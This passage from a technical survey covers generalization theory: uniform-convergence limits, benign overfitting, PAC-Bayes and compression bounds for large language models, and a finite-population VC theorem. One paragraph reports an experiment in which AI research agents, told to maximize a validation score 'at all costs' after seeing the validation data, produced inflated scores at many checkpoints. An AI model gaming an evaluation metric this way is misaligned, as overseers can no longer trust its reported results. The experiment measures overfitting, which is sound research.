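The theorem concerns particular learning problems, though accounts of this work often claim more. Leroux and colleagues write that the work proves that any uniform bound over a fixed set of rules must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorize random noise. But the proof does not use models that memorize noise and have high true error. In the linear example, every rule that remains has a tiny true error. The evidence for the ReLU network is an experiment whose result depends on the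 radii. With an outer radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified the moved points perfectly and the argument failed. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularization.

The more important restriction is that the theorem concerns gaps in both directions. The gap in the example comes from a good rule that looks terrible on an unlucky sample. As with ERM, a guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, a bad rule that looks good. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the restriction but reply that existing techniques limit both directions at once. For example, Rademacher complexity does so because swapping heads and tails in its coin flips doesn't change it.

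*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that their theorem can't have a one-sided version. If we restrict the class to the learned rules, and all of them have a true error of about 0.004%, then none can have a true error that exceeds its training error by more than that. But this defense of uniform convergence doesn't explain why the learned rules are good, because we have to know that they are before we can restrict the class to them. A useful one-sided bound would have to identify the good rules by some other property.

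The theorem doesn't contradict the equivalence between learnability and uniform convergence, because a class of rules is learnable only if some method can learn it under every distribution, and the example uses just one. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that no method could learn the example's class under all distributions.

### A surrogate for the learned rule

In the papaya example, setting the million noise weights to zero would leave a rule with one weight, for which uniform convergence works well. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this into a general method. They choose a surrogate, a rule related to the learned one but less closely tied to the training data, and split the learned rule's expected gap into three parts:

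- the learned rule's true error minus the surrogate's true error,
- the surrogate's true error minus its training error,
- the surrogate's training error minus the learned rule's training error.

The sum always equals the gap we want, because the surrogate's errors cancel. Only the middle part requires uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates.

In their simplest example, each papaya has 100 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and a papaya is tasty if at most half of its features are present. The learned rule is wrong only on the exact opposites of the training papayas, where every feature is reversed, unless the opposite is also in the training sample. With 1,000 training papayas, the rule's true error is at most 1,000/2¹⁰⁰, but for practically every training sample, it gets every papaya wrong in the bad sample made up of the opposites. The VC dimension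 of the class of such rules is at least n, the number of training papayas.

Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by discarding the first k features of every training papaya and redrawing them at random for each prediction. This doesn't change the average true error. But the surrogate mislabels the opposite of a training papaya only if the k new features match the old ones, which has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. With 100 features in total, their bound on the expected gap of the original rule is 1.4 percentage points for k = 20 and 0.0013 points for k = 30.

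So discarding a little information about the data can restore uniform convergence. How much this explains depends on the other two parts of the split, which need a separate argument. If the surrogate doesn't depend on the data at all, uniform convergence holds trivially, because there is only one surrogate, and the split just restates the original problem. Negrea and colleagues accept this and describe their method as separating the part of the explanation that uniform convergence supplies from the rest. In both of their examples, they could find a good surrogate because they had a closed-form formula for the learned rule, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network.

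### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the examples so far, the learned rules fit labels that contained no errors. Some large networks fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, which is harder to explain. Bartlett and Long call this benign overfitting because the rule fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, but this does little harm to its predictions.

Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the newcomer predicts the sweetness of a papaya from p measurements, and each training papaya's sweetness includes random noise of variance 1. They use least squares if there are fewer measurements than papayas. If there are more, many linear rules fit the data exactly, and they choose the one with the shortest weight vector, called the minimum-norm interpolant. If the measurements are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, the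 expected extra squared error from fitting the noise in 100 papayas is p/(99 − p) for p below 99 and 100/(p − 101) for p above 101.

| Measurements, p | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When p is close to n, almost no rule fits all the data, and the one that does has huge weights. With many more measurements, the method can spread the same noise over many small weights. If the extra measurements also carry some information about sweetness, the test error can first fall as p grows, then rise to a peak near p = n, and then fall again. Researchers have found this pattern, called double descent, in both linear regression and neural networks. Classical bounds describe only the part up to the peak, because they allow a larger gap for every added parameter.

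A low cost of noise isn't enough for good predictions. With 1,000 equally variable measurements and 100 papayas, the minimum-norm rule recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight. For benign overfitting, the data need a few directions that vary strongly and carry the signal, together with very many weak directions that can absorb the noise. Bartlett, Long and two colleagues made this precise in 2019. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along their main directions, and for each k define

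r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

If the directions after the k-th all have the same variance, both quantities equal the number of those directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The minimum-norm rule's error approaches the lowest possible error if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero and the signal stays bounded. For example, one strong direction and n² equally weak ones meet these conditions, with k* = 1.

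Two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. The learned rule's training error is 0 and its true error approaches σ², the variance of the noise, so the gap approaches σ². Negrea and colleagues prove that for any class that contains the learned rule with probability above 2/3, the largest expected gap does not settle at or below 1.5σ². Their surrogate is the minimum-norm rule that the method would have learned from the same papayas without noise in the sweetness. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates, and the other parts of the split account for the noise.

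*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) keeps more of the classical approach. In a similar regression problem, it proves that no bound based on the norm alone can show any learning, and that no ordinary uniform convergence bound can show that the error approaches the best possible. But a uniform bound on the true errors of only those low-norm rules that fit the training data perfectly is tight enough to show this, so uniform convergence with this restriction can account for some cases of benign overfitting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* has since proved a conjecture about the failure of one-sided uniform convergence in this regression setting, for problems with at least one informative measurement.

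### Two islands with the same learned rule

A bound for a trained model often depends only on the model, the sample size n and the confidence δ. Norm-based bounds usually have this form once the margin and the fit are fixed. Bartlett and Long prove that for minimum-norm regression, every bound of this form is sometimes far too high. Their result holds however the bound is proved, and it concerns guarantees that a rule is good, so the objection to the 2019 theorem doesn't apply to it.

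The proof compares two islands. On the first, the number of kinds of papaya is a fixed multiple of n, and the newcomer sees a substantial share of these kinds exactly once. For each kind seen once, the learned rule predicts the noisy sweetness of the one papaya seen. The next papaya of that kind has fresh noise, so the expected squared error is twice the noise variance. On the second island, no two papayas are alike, and the learned rule fits the noise along the weak directions without harming its predictions for new papayas.

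Averaging the sweetness of identical papayas on the first island doesn't change the minimum-norm rule. Bartlett and Long choose the noise on the second island so that its samples have the same distribution as these averaged ones. The learned rules then have the same distribution on both islands, but different errors. A bound that is valid on the first island must be large, so it is also large on the second, where the rule's error is within about 1/√n of the best possible. More precisely, for most values of n, the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

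The theorem makes the mild assumption that the bound doesn't get much worse when n increases by a moderate factor. It needs this assumption because averaging makes the sample smaller. A simple way around the result is to look at the training data as well as the rule. For example, the newcomer could tell from repeated papayas which island they were on.

### Bounds that ignore the algorithm or the distribution

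Access to the training data is not enough, in general, to make a bound tight. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers bounds that may use the sample, the learned rule and the class. It calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning method and every distribution.

Take the island of the no-free-lunch argument, where coin tosses decide the tastes of d shattered kinds of papaya. We get a sample of n papayas and a rule that fits it. One possibility is that the learning method was biased toward this rule from the start and the rule happens to be perfect. Another is that the method guessed the unseen kinds at random, in which case it gets about half of them wrong. We can't tell the two apart from the sample and the rule. At least a share (d − n)/d of the kinds is unseen, so the true error is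 either 0 or about (d − n)/(2d). Any estimate must miss one of these by at least about

(d − n)/(4d).

For n ≤ d/2 this is at least 1/8. For the network with one hidden layer, which shatters 399,840 inputs, it is about 22 percentage points with 50,000 training images. The argument doesn't apply to held-out data, because they carry information about kinds that are not in the training sample.

A bound might be tighter if it also took the learning method into account. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that a method that learns certain sets of rules well can't also have a bound that is tight for every distribution. Their example uses parity rules, which pick some of a papaya's yes-or-no features and call it tasty if an odd number of those are present. Any two parity rules disagree on half of all possible papayas, so a learned parity rule has a true error of either 0 or 1/2. When there are fewer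 papayas than features, several parity rules fit the sample, and a method has to pick some over others. It may find the true rule if that is one it tends to pick, but otherwise it may pick a wrong rule that still fits the sample perfectly. For every way of estimating the true error of such a method, there is an island where the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least 14% of samples. With 11 labels instead of two, it is off by about 45 percentage points in at least 40% of samples.

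These results don't rule out a bound that is tight for one network on one kind of data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over which published bounds their theorems cover, and some researchers may not care whether a bound is tight everywhere. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state which distributions or learning methods it is meant for.

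### Bounds on the path of training

Some recent bounds do use such information. *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that doesn't depend on the VC dimension or the number of parameters. On MNIST, it agrees with the true test error to within 22% on average. But it uses distances between the training set and the test set, so we can't compute it from the training data alone. It also covers only networks that fit at most as many examples as there are numbers in each input (784 for MNIST), and Bapu and colleagues construct the weights directly instead of training them.

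The survey by Leroux and colleagues covers bounds that use the learning method. Training moves the weights step by step, and these bounds consider only the networks along that path. Since the path depends on the sample, the 2019 argument about discarding samples doesn't apply to them directly. The bounds share a common form, in which the gap is at most of order

√( (complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

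One way to measure the path's complexity is to connect its points with the shortest possible network of lines, raise each line's length to a power, and add up the results. By this measure, a path that stays in a few tight clusters is simple. The second term measures how much the path reveals about the sample, but nobody can calculate it for the training methods in common use.

The latest versions replace this term with a stability constant β, which limits how much the losses along the path can change when one training example changes. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) warns that classical stability bounds are often vacuous for models that fit their data perfectly, and examines when stability can explain good predictions. The path bounds also depend on β only through its cube root. Even if β were as small as 1/n, the bound for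 n = 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1 would be at least 11 percentage points before counting the complexity of the path.

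## Which other guarantees give informative numbers for large models?

The only informative number for a language model so far, the 37-point limit for the largest K2-Horizon model, came from counting the bits that store it. A network with W parameters of 16 bits each belongs to a class of at most 2^(16W) rules, so the union bound guarantees a gap of at most ε when

n ≥ (16W·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

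At ε = 0.05, every bit costs 139 examples and every parameter about 2,200. K2-Horizon had 40 tokens per parameter.

One way to tighten the bound is to describe the network in fewer bits. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, suggests rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training. The bound then applies to the rounded network, which is fine if that network still does well on the training set. A trained network may also have a description much shorter than any list of its parameters.

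### Paying for the description

The union bound gives every rule in a finite class the same share of δ. The newcomer can also divide δ unequally, as in structural risk minimization. Before seeing the data, they give each rule h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of h exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for ε gives a separate limit for each rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

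true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Description lengths provide a natural set of weights. Suppose the newcomer and a friend agree on a code that gives each rule its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If they toss a fair coin again and again, the tosses begin with the string for h with probability 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the string's length. At most one string can match the start of the tosses, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. With them as weights, the limit on the gap becomes

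√( (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The Occam bound does not include the number of parameters. The code that describes the network can include its architecture, its random starting weights and a decompression program, as long as whoever designs the code fixes them before seeing the data.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reduces the calculation to four steps: training a network by any method, measuring its training error, compressing it, and putting the compressed file size into the bound. Training doesn't have to account for the compression scheme. If the scheme suits the trained network poorly, the bound is loose but still valid.

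The compression has to be severe. The image network with one hidden layer takes up 19.4 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 50 percentage points only if the network can be described in 36,000 bits or fewer, and a gap of at most five points only if it can be described in 356 bits or fewer.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound charges for identifying one exact network, although many similar networks may predict equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this cost by letting the newcomer pick a rule at random. The prior P is a probability distribution over rules that the newcomer fixes before seeing the data. The posterior Q is any distribution over rules that they choose afterward. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the newcomer doesn't have to believe the prior or use Bayes' theorem. The cost is the relative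 entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q.

It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on rules that are improbable under P.

To derive the bound, let g(h) be the true error of h minus its training error, and fix a positive number λ in advance. For any single rule, the calculation behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that exp(λg(h)) has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/(8n)) over samples. This remains true if we also average over rules drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds its expected value by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is one for which

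average of exp(λg(h)) over P ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.

The last step changes the average from P to Q. Multiplying and dividing by Q(h) shows that the left-hand side is at least the average over Q of exp(λg(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h))). Because the exponential function is convex, this is at least exp(λ·(average of g over Q) − KL(Q‖P)). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

average of g over Q ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

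Leroux and colleagues trace this form to Olivier Catoni. The best λ depends on KL(Q‖P), which the newcomer doesn't know in advance. A common version of the bound avoids λ at the cost of a slightly larger logarithm:

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Both errors are averages over rules drawn from Q. If Q always picks the same rule h, the relative entropy is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the Occam bound apart from the ln n term.

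Softness thresholds show the advantage of picking a predictor at random. Suppose softness runs from 0 to 1 and the prior over thresholds is uniform. Any single threshold has probability zero under this prior, so the Occam bound is infinite. But if all thresholds between 0.40 and 0.41 do about equally well on the training papayas, the newcomer can draw one of them at random. The relative entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6, and with 1,000 papayas and δ = 0.05 the gap is at most 8.5 points.

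For a network, we can define P by adding normally distributed noise of variance σ² to each starting weight, and Q by doing the same to each trained weight. The relative entropy is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2σ². More noise makes the bound tighter, as long as the noisy network still fits the training data.

### The first informative bounds for networks

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to calculate bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. According to Wilson, the bounds were informative for networks trained on real MNIST digits and vacuous for networks trained on noisy ones. A bound should differ between these cases, because the random-label experiments ruled out any informative bound that ignores the labels.

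The Occam bound behaves the same way, and we can calculate why. Given the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a description of a network determines the label it gives each one. Distinguishing all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the images takes about 166,000 bits. Nearly every random labeling therefore needs a description of at least about that length, and so does any network that fits it. With 166,000 bits and 50,000 images, the limit on the gap is 107 percentage points. The true labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description.

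Wilson cites a 2022 bound showing, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. For a network of similar size, the 1971 theorem limited the gap between training error and true error to 333 percentage points. But researchers usually get the tightest bounds for image networks by altering the training procedure to make the bound small, so these bounds don't directly cover networks trained in the ordinary way.

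### From documents to tokens

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculated the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, the largest with nearly a billion parameters. They treated each document as one independent example and mixed random guessing into the predictions to cap the loss. To make the models compressible, they trained only a short list of numbers. A fixed random projection turned this list into changes to the starting weights, so a random seed and the list were enough to rebuild the model.

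This worked only with very strong compression, because a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than it has training documents. The compressed models produced ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead, without assuming that they are independent. Given the text so far, the next token has an expected loss under the distribution that produces the text. The difference between the actual and expected loss averages to zero whatever came before. A running sum of these differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality bounds it in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms. The Occam bound therefore still holds, with the number of tokens in place of n.

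This makes ordinary rounding sufficient. Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, using published versions with 2 to 4 bits per weight and a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. With 2 bits per weight and 10% random guessing mixed into the model's predictions, their formula implies that the true loss, measured as −ln p, exceeds the training loss by at most about 2.6. Guessing at random from the model's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4.

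The change from documents to tokens also narrows what the bound covers. The bound limits the loss we would see if we kept every context in the training text and redrew only the next token. It doesn't cover the new contexts that users supply. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorizing the originals. They estimated the loss on redrawn tokens for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. That correlation makes the loss a useful indicator, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to new contexts.

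### Bounds that improve with size

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, D the number of training tokens and C the length of the model's description, times ln 2, divided by D. Apart from a negligible term in C, their limit on the true loss is

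training loss + C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + cost of rounding,

where Σ measures the variation in the loss. The √(2C) comes from mixing in random guesses. In the 2024 bound, the full range of the loss multiplied √C. Here its counterpart, ln V, multiplies C, which is much smaller than √C when C is well below 1.

A typical case has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. C is then about 0.1, and the four terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8. With a training loss of about 2, the true loss is at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing.

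They also calculated the bound at 4 bits per parameter for the Pythia models, a public family that starts at 70 million parameters. Both the bound and the training loss fell as the models grew. But C stays the same when the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter are both fixed, so the largest term in the gap didn't shrink.

To shrink C, we need a description of the model that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to retrain a model instead of listing its weights. The method uses two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real text. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches of text, using random numbers that anyone with the same seed can reproduce. A selection rule accepts one batch so that the accepted text has the same distribution as the teacher's,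 and the student trains on it.

Anyone with the starting weights and the seed can rebuild the student from the list of accepted candidates. Each entry in the list takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead, so the description grows only when the teacher has learned something that the student hasn't. The description's length doesn't depend on how many parameters the two models have or how unpredictable the text is.

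Qiu and colleagues tested this on web text, treating each of 96 characters as a token. With 2 billion training tokens, the bound on the true loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Random guessing gives a loss of 4.56. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap allowed by the bound fell to 0.26 at the largest size. The table compares the gaps.

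| Bound | Parameters | Training tokens | Limit on the gap | Loss of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per weight | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Finzi and colleagues, typical case | any number | 20 per parameter | about 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues, single characters | 247 million | 4.9 billion | 0.26 | 4.6 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because a character carries less information than a word or part of a word. In practice, the gap is very small for models that see each training text only once or a few times, so all three limits are much too high.

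The method's guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, which is the model trained on real text. Finding the accepted candidates takes time that grows exponentially with the relative entropy, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the description without producing it. The bound still holds because it requires only that a description of that length exists. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the description kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

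### Tuning a prompt or a few parameters

An existing model can serve as part of the code or prior, provided that its training data didn't include the user's examples. The complexity term in the guarantee then counts only what the user adds to the model.

The smallest addition is a prompt, an instruction in ordinary words. In 2023 Victor Akinwande and colleagues used a language model as the prior, so a prompt's weight is the probability the model gives to its text. Madras, Safyan and Zhang report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) that the resulting bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error when there were many examples.

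Madras and colleagues tried to do the same with very few examples. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, whether online comments were hate speech, and searched automatically for better prompts. To improve the prior, they first gave the language model a description of the task, which made short, relevant prompts more probable. The table shows their bounds at 90% confidence, adjusted to 160 examples for each prompt.

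| Prompt | Text given to the prior | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | none | 20.0% | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| Written by hand | task description | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimized for accuracy | task description | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimized for the bound | none | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| Optimized for the bound | task description | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

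The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?" The prompt optimized only for accuracy was a long sentence listing race, religion and other characteristics. It had the lowest training error but a higher test error than the short prompt, and its bound was nearly vacuous because its prior probability was low.

Even the best bound is four times the test error. The figures from Madras and colleagues leave out a factor of 2 in the last term of the formula they state. With that factor included, the formula would give 61% for this prompt. Solving the inequality behind the formula exactly gives 37%, so the bound is still informative. A prompt written before seeing the data doesn't need a prior. Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to 8.5 percentage points above its error on 160 examples.

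A user can also adjust some of a model's parameters while learning very little from the data. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) randomly change a small part of a model such as Llama3.1-8B and record only whether the new version does better on the training examples. After b comparisons, there are at most 2ᵇ possible final models, however many parameters have changed. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this guarantees a gap of at most five points for up to 66 comparisons and at most ten points for up to 283. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, a few hundred evaluations consistently improved the models.

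*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the same counting to AI agents that do machine learning research. The agents ran on Claude Opus and repeatedly checked the models they developed against one validation set. In one experiment, an agent learned only whether each new model beat its best so far. If it tests at most 50 models, the first seven successes can fall in about 14 million patterns. With 5,000 validation examples, this limits the gap to 2.4 points for the first success and 4.7 for the seventh.

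In another experiment, a second agent received the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens. It largely matched the first agent's results. The bound for all messages of this length is loose, at about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But Bertran and colleagues also checked for overfitting directly, by letting agents see the validation data and telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs. That score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These false gains disappeared when a second agent worked from the short summary.

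### Stability and information

Two other kinds of guarantee are based on how strongly the learned rule depends on the training examples, and the first uses algorithmic stability. Suppose that replacing one training papaya never changes the learned rule's probability of error on any papaya by more than β. A training papaya and a new papaya come from the same source, so on average they differ only in that the method trained on one of them. The expected gap between the error on training papayas and the error on new ones is therefore at most β, however large the class of rules is. But the random-label experiments imply that β is about 0.9 or more for Inception's training method.

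The second kind uses mutual information, which measures how much the learned rule reveals about the sample. It is the average relative entropy between the method's output on a particular sample and its output over all samples, so it plays the same role as KL(Q‖P) in PAC-Bayes. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, give the standard result that if the mutual information is I and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)). The mutual information can be infinite when a method computes continuous weights from continuous data without any randomness, because the weights may then identify the sample exactly.

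In a later version, a coin toss for each of n pairs of papayas decides which of the two is used for training. Let J be the information that the learned rule gives about the tosses when all 2n papayas are known. The expected gap is then at most √(2J/n). J is at most n·ln 2, so the bound is always finite, but for a rule that reveals every toss it is 118 percentage points. Lu and colleagues extend this to n training papayas drawn without replacement from n + m. For large networks, the main difficulty is estimating the information in so many weights, so some versions use only the network's predictions.

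### What an informative bound explains

A held-out test gives a tighter number than any of these bounds with much less work. As *Basics of generalization theory* points out, bounds are meant to help us understand which architectures, training methods and data lead to good predictions.

Wilson argues that bounds based on compression already provide much of this understanding, and that deep learning does not require "rethinking generalization." On this view, a network can fit random labels and still predict well on real ones because it belongs to a flexible class, but training favors simple rules whenever they fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, in contrast to the hard restriction of a small class. Similarly, a polynomial of degree 150 can fit simple data with a simple curve and also fit pure noise, if training penalizes the coefficients of higher-degree terms more heavily.

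The argument refutes the claim that no known theory allows for such behavior. The Occam bound is an old result with a short proof, and it distinguishes real labels from random ones. But a bound can be informative without predicting which of two networks will do better. The large comparisons of complexity measures showed that even a measure that often tracks test error can change in the wrong direction. A bound that allows a gap of 1.8 when the real gap is close to zero could easily make the same mistake. The language-model bounds have done better on one important comparison, because they improve with model size, as test loss does.

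The bounds also do not explain why training finds compressible models. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that one of their arguments "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". They infer the low complexity from the shape of the training curve, so a different curve would have given a different result.

Wilson suggests, as a partial answer, that among the settings that fit the data, far more predict well than badly. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. The resulting network predicted nearly as well as one trained in the usual way. PAC-Bayes shows why this could work. If a share p of settings under the prior fits the data, the first one drawn that fits is a random draw from that share, and the relative entropy is ln(1/p). If one setting in a billion fits, the relative entropy is about 21, and with 1,000 examples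 the bound on the gap is about 12 points, regardless of the number of parameters.

This leaves the question of why so many settings fit real data. The data must be part of the answer, because hardly any settings would fit random labels. Size also matters, since Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed shorter descriptions to reach the same loss. Wilson cites evidence that both large networks and real-world data favor patterns with short descriptions, but calls it an open question why larger networks favor them more strongly.

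## Can the theorem be restated for a finite population?

Most of the guarantees so far treat new data as further draws from a fixed probability distribution. But the counting step of the 1971 proof works for any 2n papayas, however they were picked. So it may be possible to leave the distribution out and prove a theorem about a finite population.

Suppose a stall holds n + k papayas. Each has a definite color, softness and taste, though nobody has tasted any yet. The newcomer draws n papayas without replacement, tastes them, trains on them, and uses the chosen rule to predict the taste of the other k. A rule's remaining error is the share of those k papayas it mislabels, and its gap is now the difference between its remaining error and its training error. We ask in what share of all possible draws at least one rule in the class has a large gap, rather than how probable a large gap is.

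### Six papayas

With six papayas, we can count the draws by hand. We number them 1 to 6 from firmest to softest and suppose only the last three are tasty. With 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty, the labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The newcomer can draw three papayas in 20 ways and uses the softness thresholds, which can label the six papayas in seven ways.

| Papayas the rule calls tasty | Papayas it mislabels | Gap between drawn and remaining papayas |
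|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 in 18 draws, 1 in 2 draws |
| 2 to 6 | 2, 3 | 0 in 12 draws, 2/3 in 8 draws |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | 1/3 in all 20 |
| 4 to 6 | none | 0 in all 20 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | 1/3 in all 20 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 0 in 12 draws, 2/3 in 8 draws |
| none | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 in 18 draws, 1 in 2 draws |

The largest gap in the class is 1 only if the newcomer draws papayas 1, 2 and 3 or papayas 4, 5 and 6. In the first case, every training papaya is "not tasty", so the rule that calls nothing tasty makes no errors on them, but it is wrong about all three papayas left on the stall.

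The largest gap is at least 2/3 only when papayas 2 and 3 end up together, either both drawn or both left, or papayas 4 and 5 do. Each happens in 8 draws and both happen in 4, so at least one happens in 12. In the other 8 draws, the largest gap is 1/3, because the rule that mislabels only papaya 3 always has that gap. Overall, the largest gap is 1/3 in 8 draws, 2/3 in 10 and 1 in 2.

The union bound is already loose here. Adding up the draws in which each rule has a gap of at least 2/3 gives 2 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 20, the total number of draws, but only 12 draws produce a gap that large for at least one rule.

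This count used all six labels, but the newcomer knows only three. A useful theorem therefore has to limit the share of bad draws for every possible set of labels.

### Höltgen and Williamson's theorem

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, prove such a theorem by adapting a proof from Vapnik's 1982 book. Let the class have VC dimension d, let k be at least n, and let n be greater than 2/ε. Then the share of draws in which some rule's gap exceeds ε is below

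9·(2n)ᵈ/d!·exp(−ε²n/4).

The theorem puts no condition on the papayas or their labels. It also doesn't involve probability, because it only counts draws. As Höltgen and Williamson note, reading the share of draws as a probability requires assuming that every draw is equally likely.

The 1971 proof compared the training sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution. Here the second sample consists of n of the k papayas left on the stall, which is why k must be at least n. Suppose that, after some draw, a rule's remaining error is more than ε above its training error. Over all possible second samples, the rule makes n times its remaining error in mistakes on average, and the median number of mistakes is less than one away from that average. Since n is greater than 2/ε, one mistake is less than εn/2. So in at least half of the second samples, the rule's error rate is less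 than ε/2 below its remaining error, and therefore more than ε/2 above its training error. The same argument works if the remaining error is too low instead of too high. It follows that

share of draws with a gap above ε ≤ 2·(share of pairs of samples on which some rule's error rates differ by more than ε/2).

Using the median also relaxes the condition on n. The 1971 proof used Chebyshev's inequality and required n to be at least 2/ε², which is 800 papayas for ε = 0.05, while the new condition requires only 41.

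The rest is the old counting argument. For any 2n papayas, the share of splits in which some rule's two error rates differ by more than ε is below

3·Π(2n)·exp(−ε²n).

Replacing ε with ε/2 turns the exponent into −ε²n/4. Vapnik's bound on the growth function, 1.5·(2n)ᵈ/d!, then makes the leading constant 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9.

Höltgen and Williamson also bound the gap between the training error and the error on the whole stock, including the papayas already tasted. If the training error is more than ε below the whole-stock error, the drawn papayas contain fewer than their share of the rule's mistakes. The remaining papayas then contain more than their share, and their error is above the whole-stock error by at least another (n/k)·ε. The two samples therefore differ by more than (1/2 + n/k)·ε at least half the time, and the exponent becomes −ε²n(1/2 + n/k)².

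As k grows with n fixed, n/k goes to zero and this exponent approaches −ε²n/4. Removing n papayas from a huge stock hardly changes it, so drawing without replacement approaches drawing with replacement, and the error on the remaining papayas approaches the error on the whole stock. In the limit, both bounds become Vapnik's 1982 bound for i.i.d. data.

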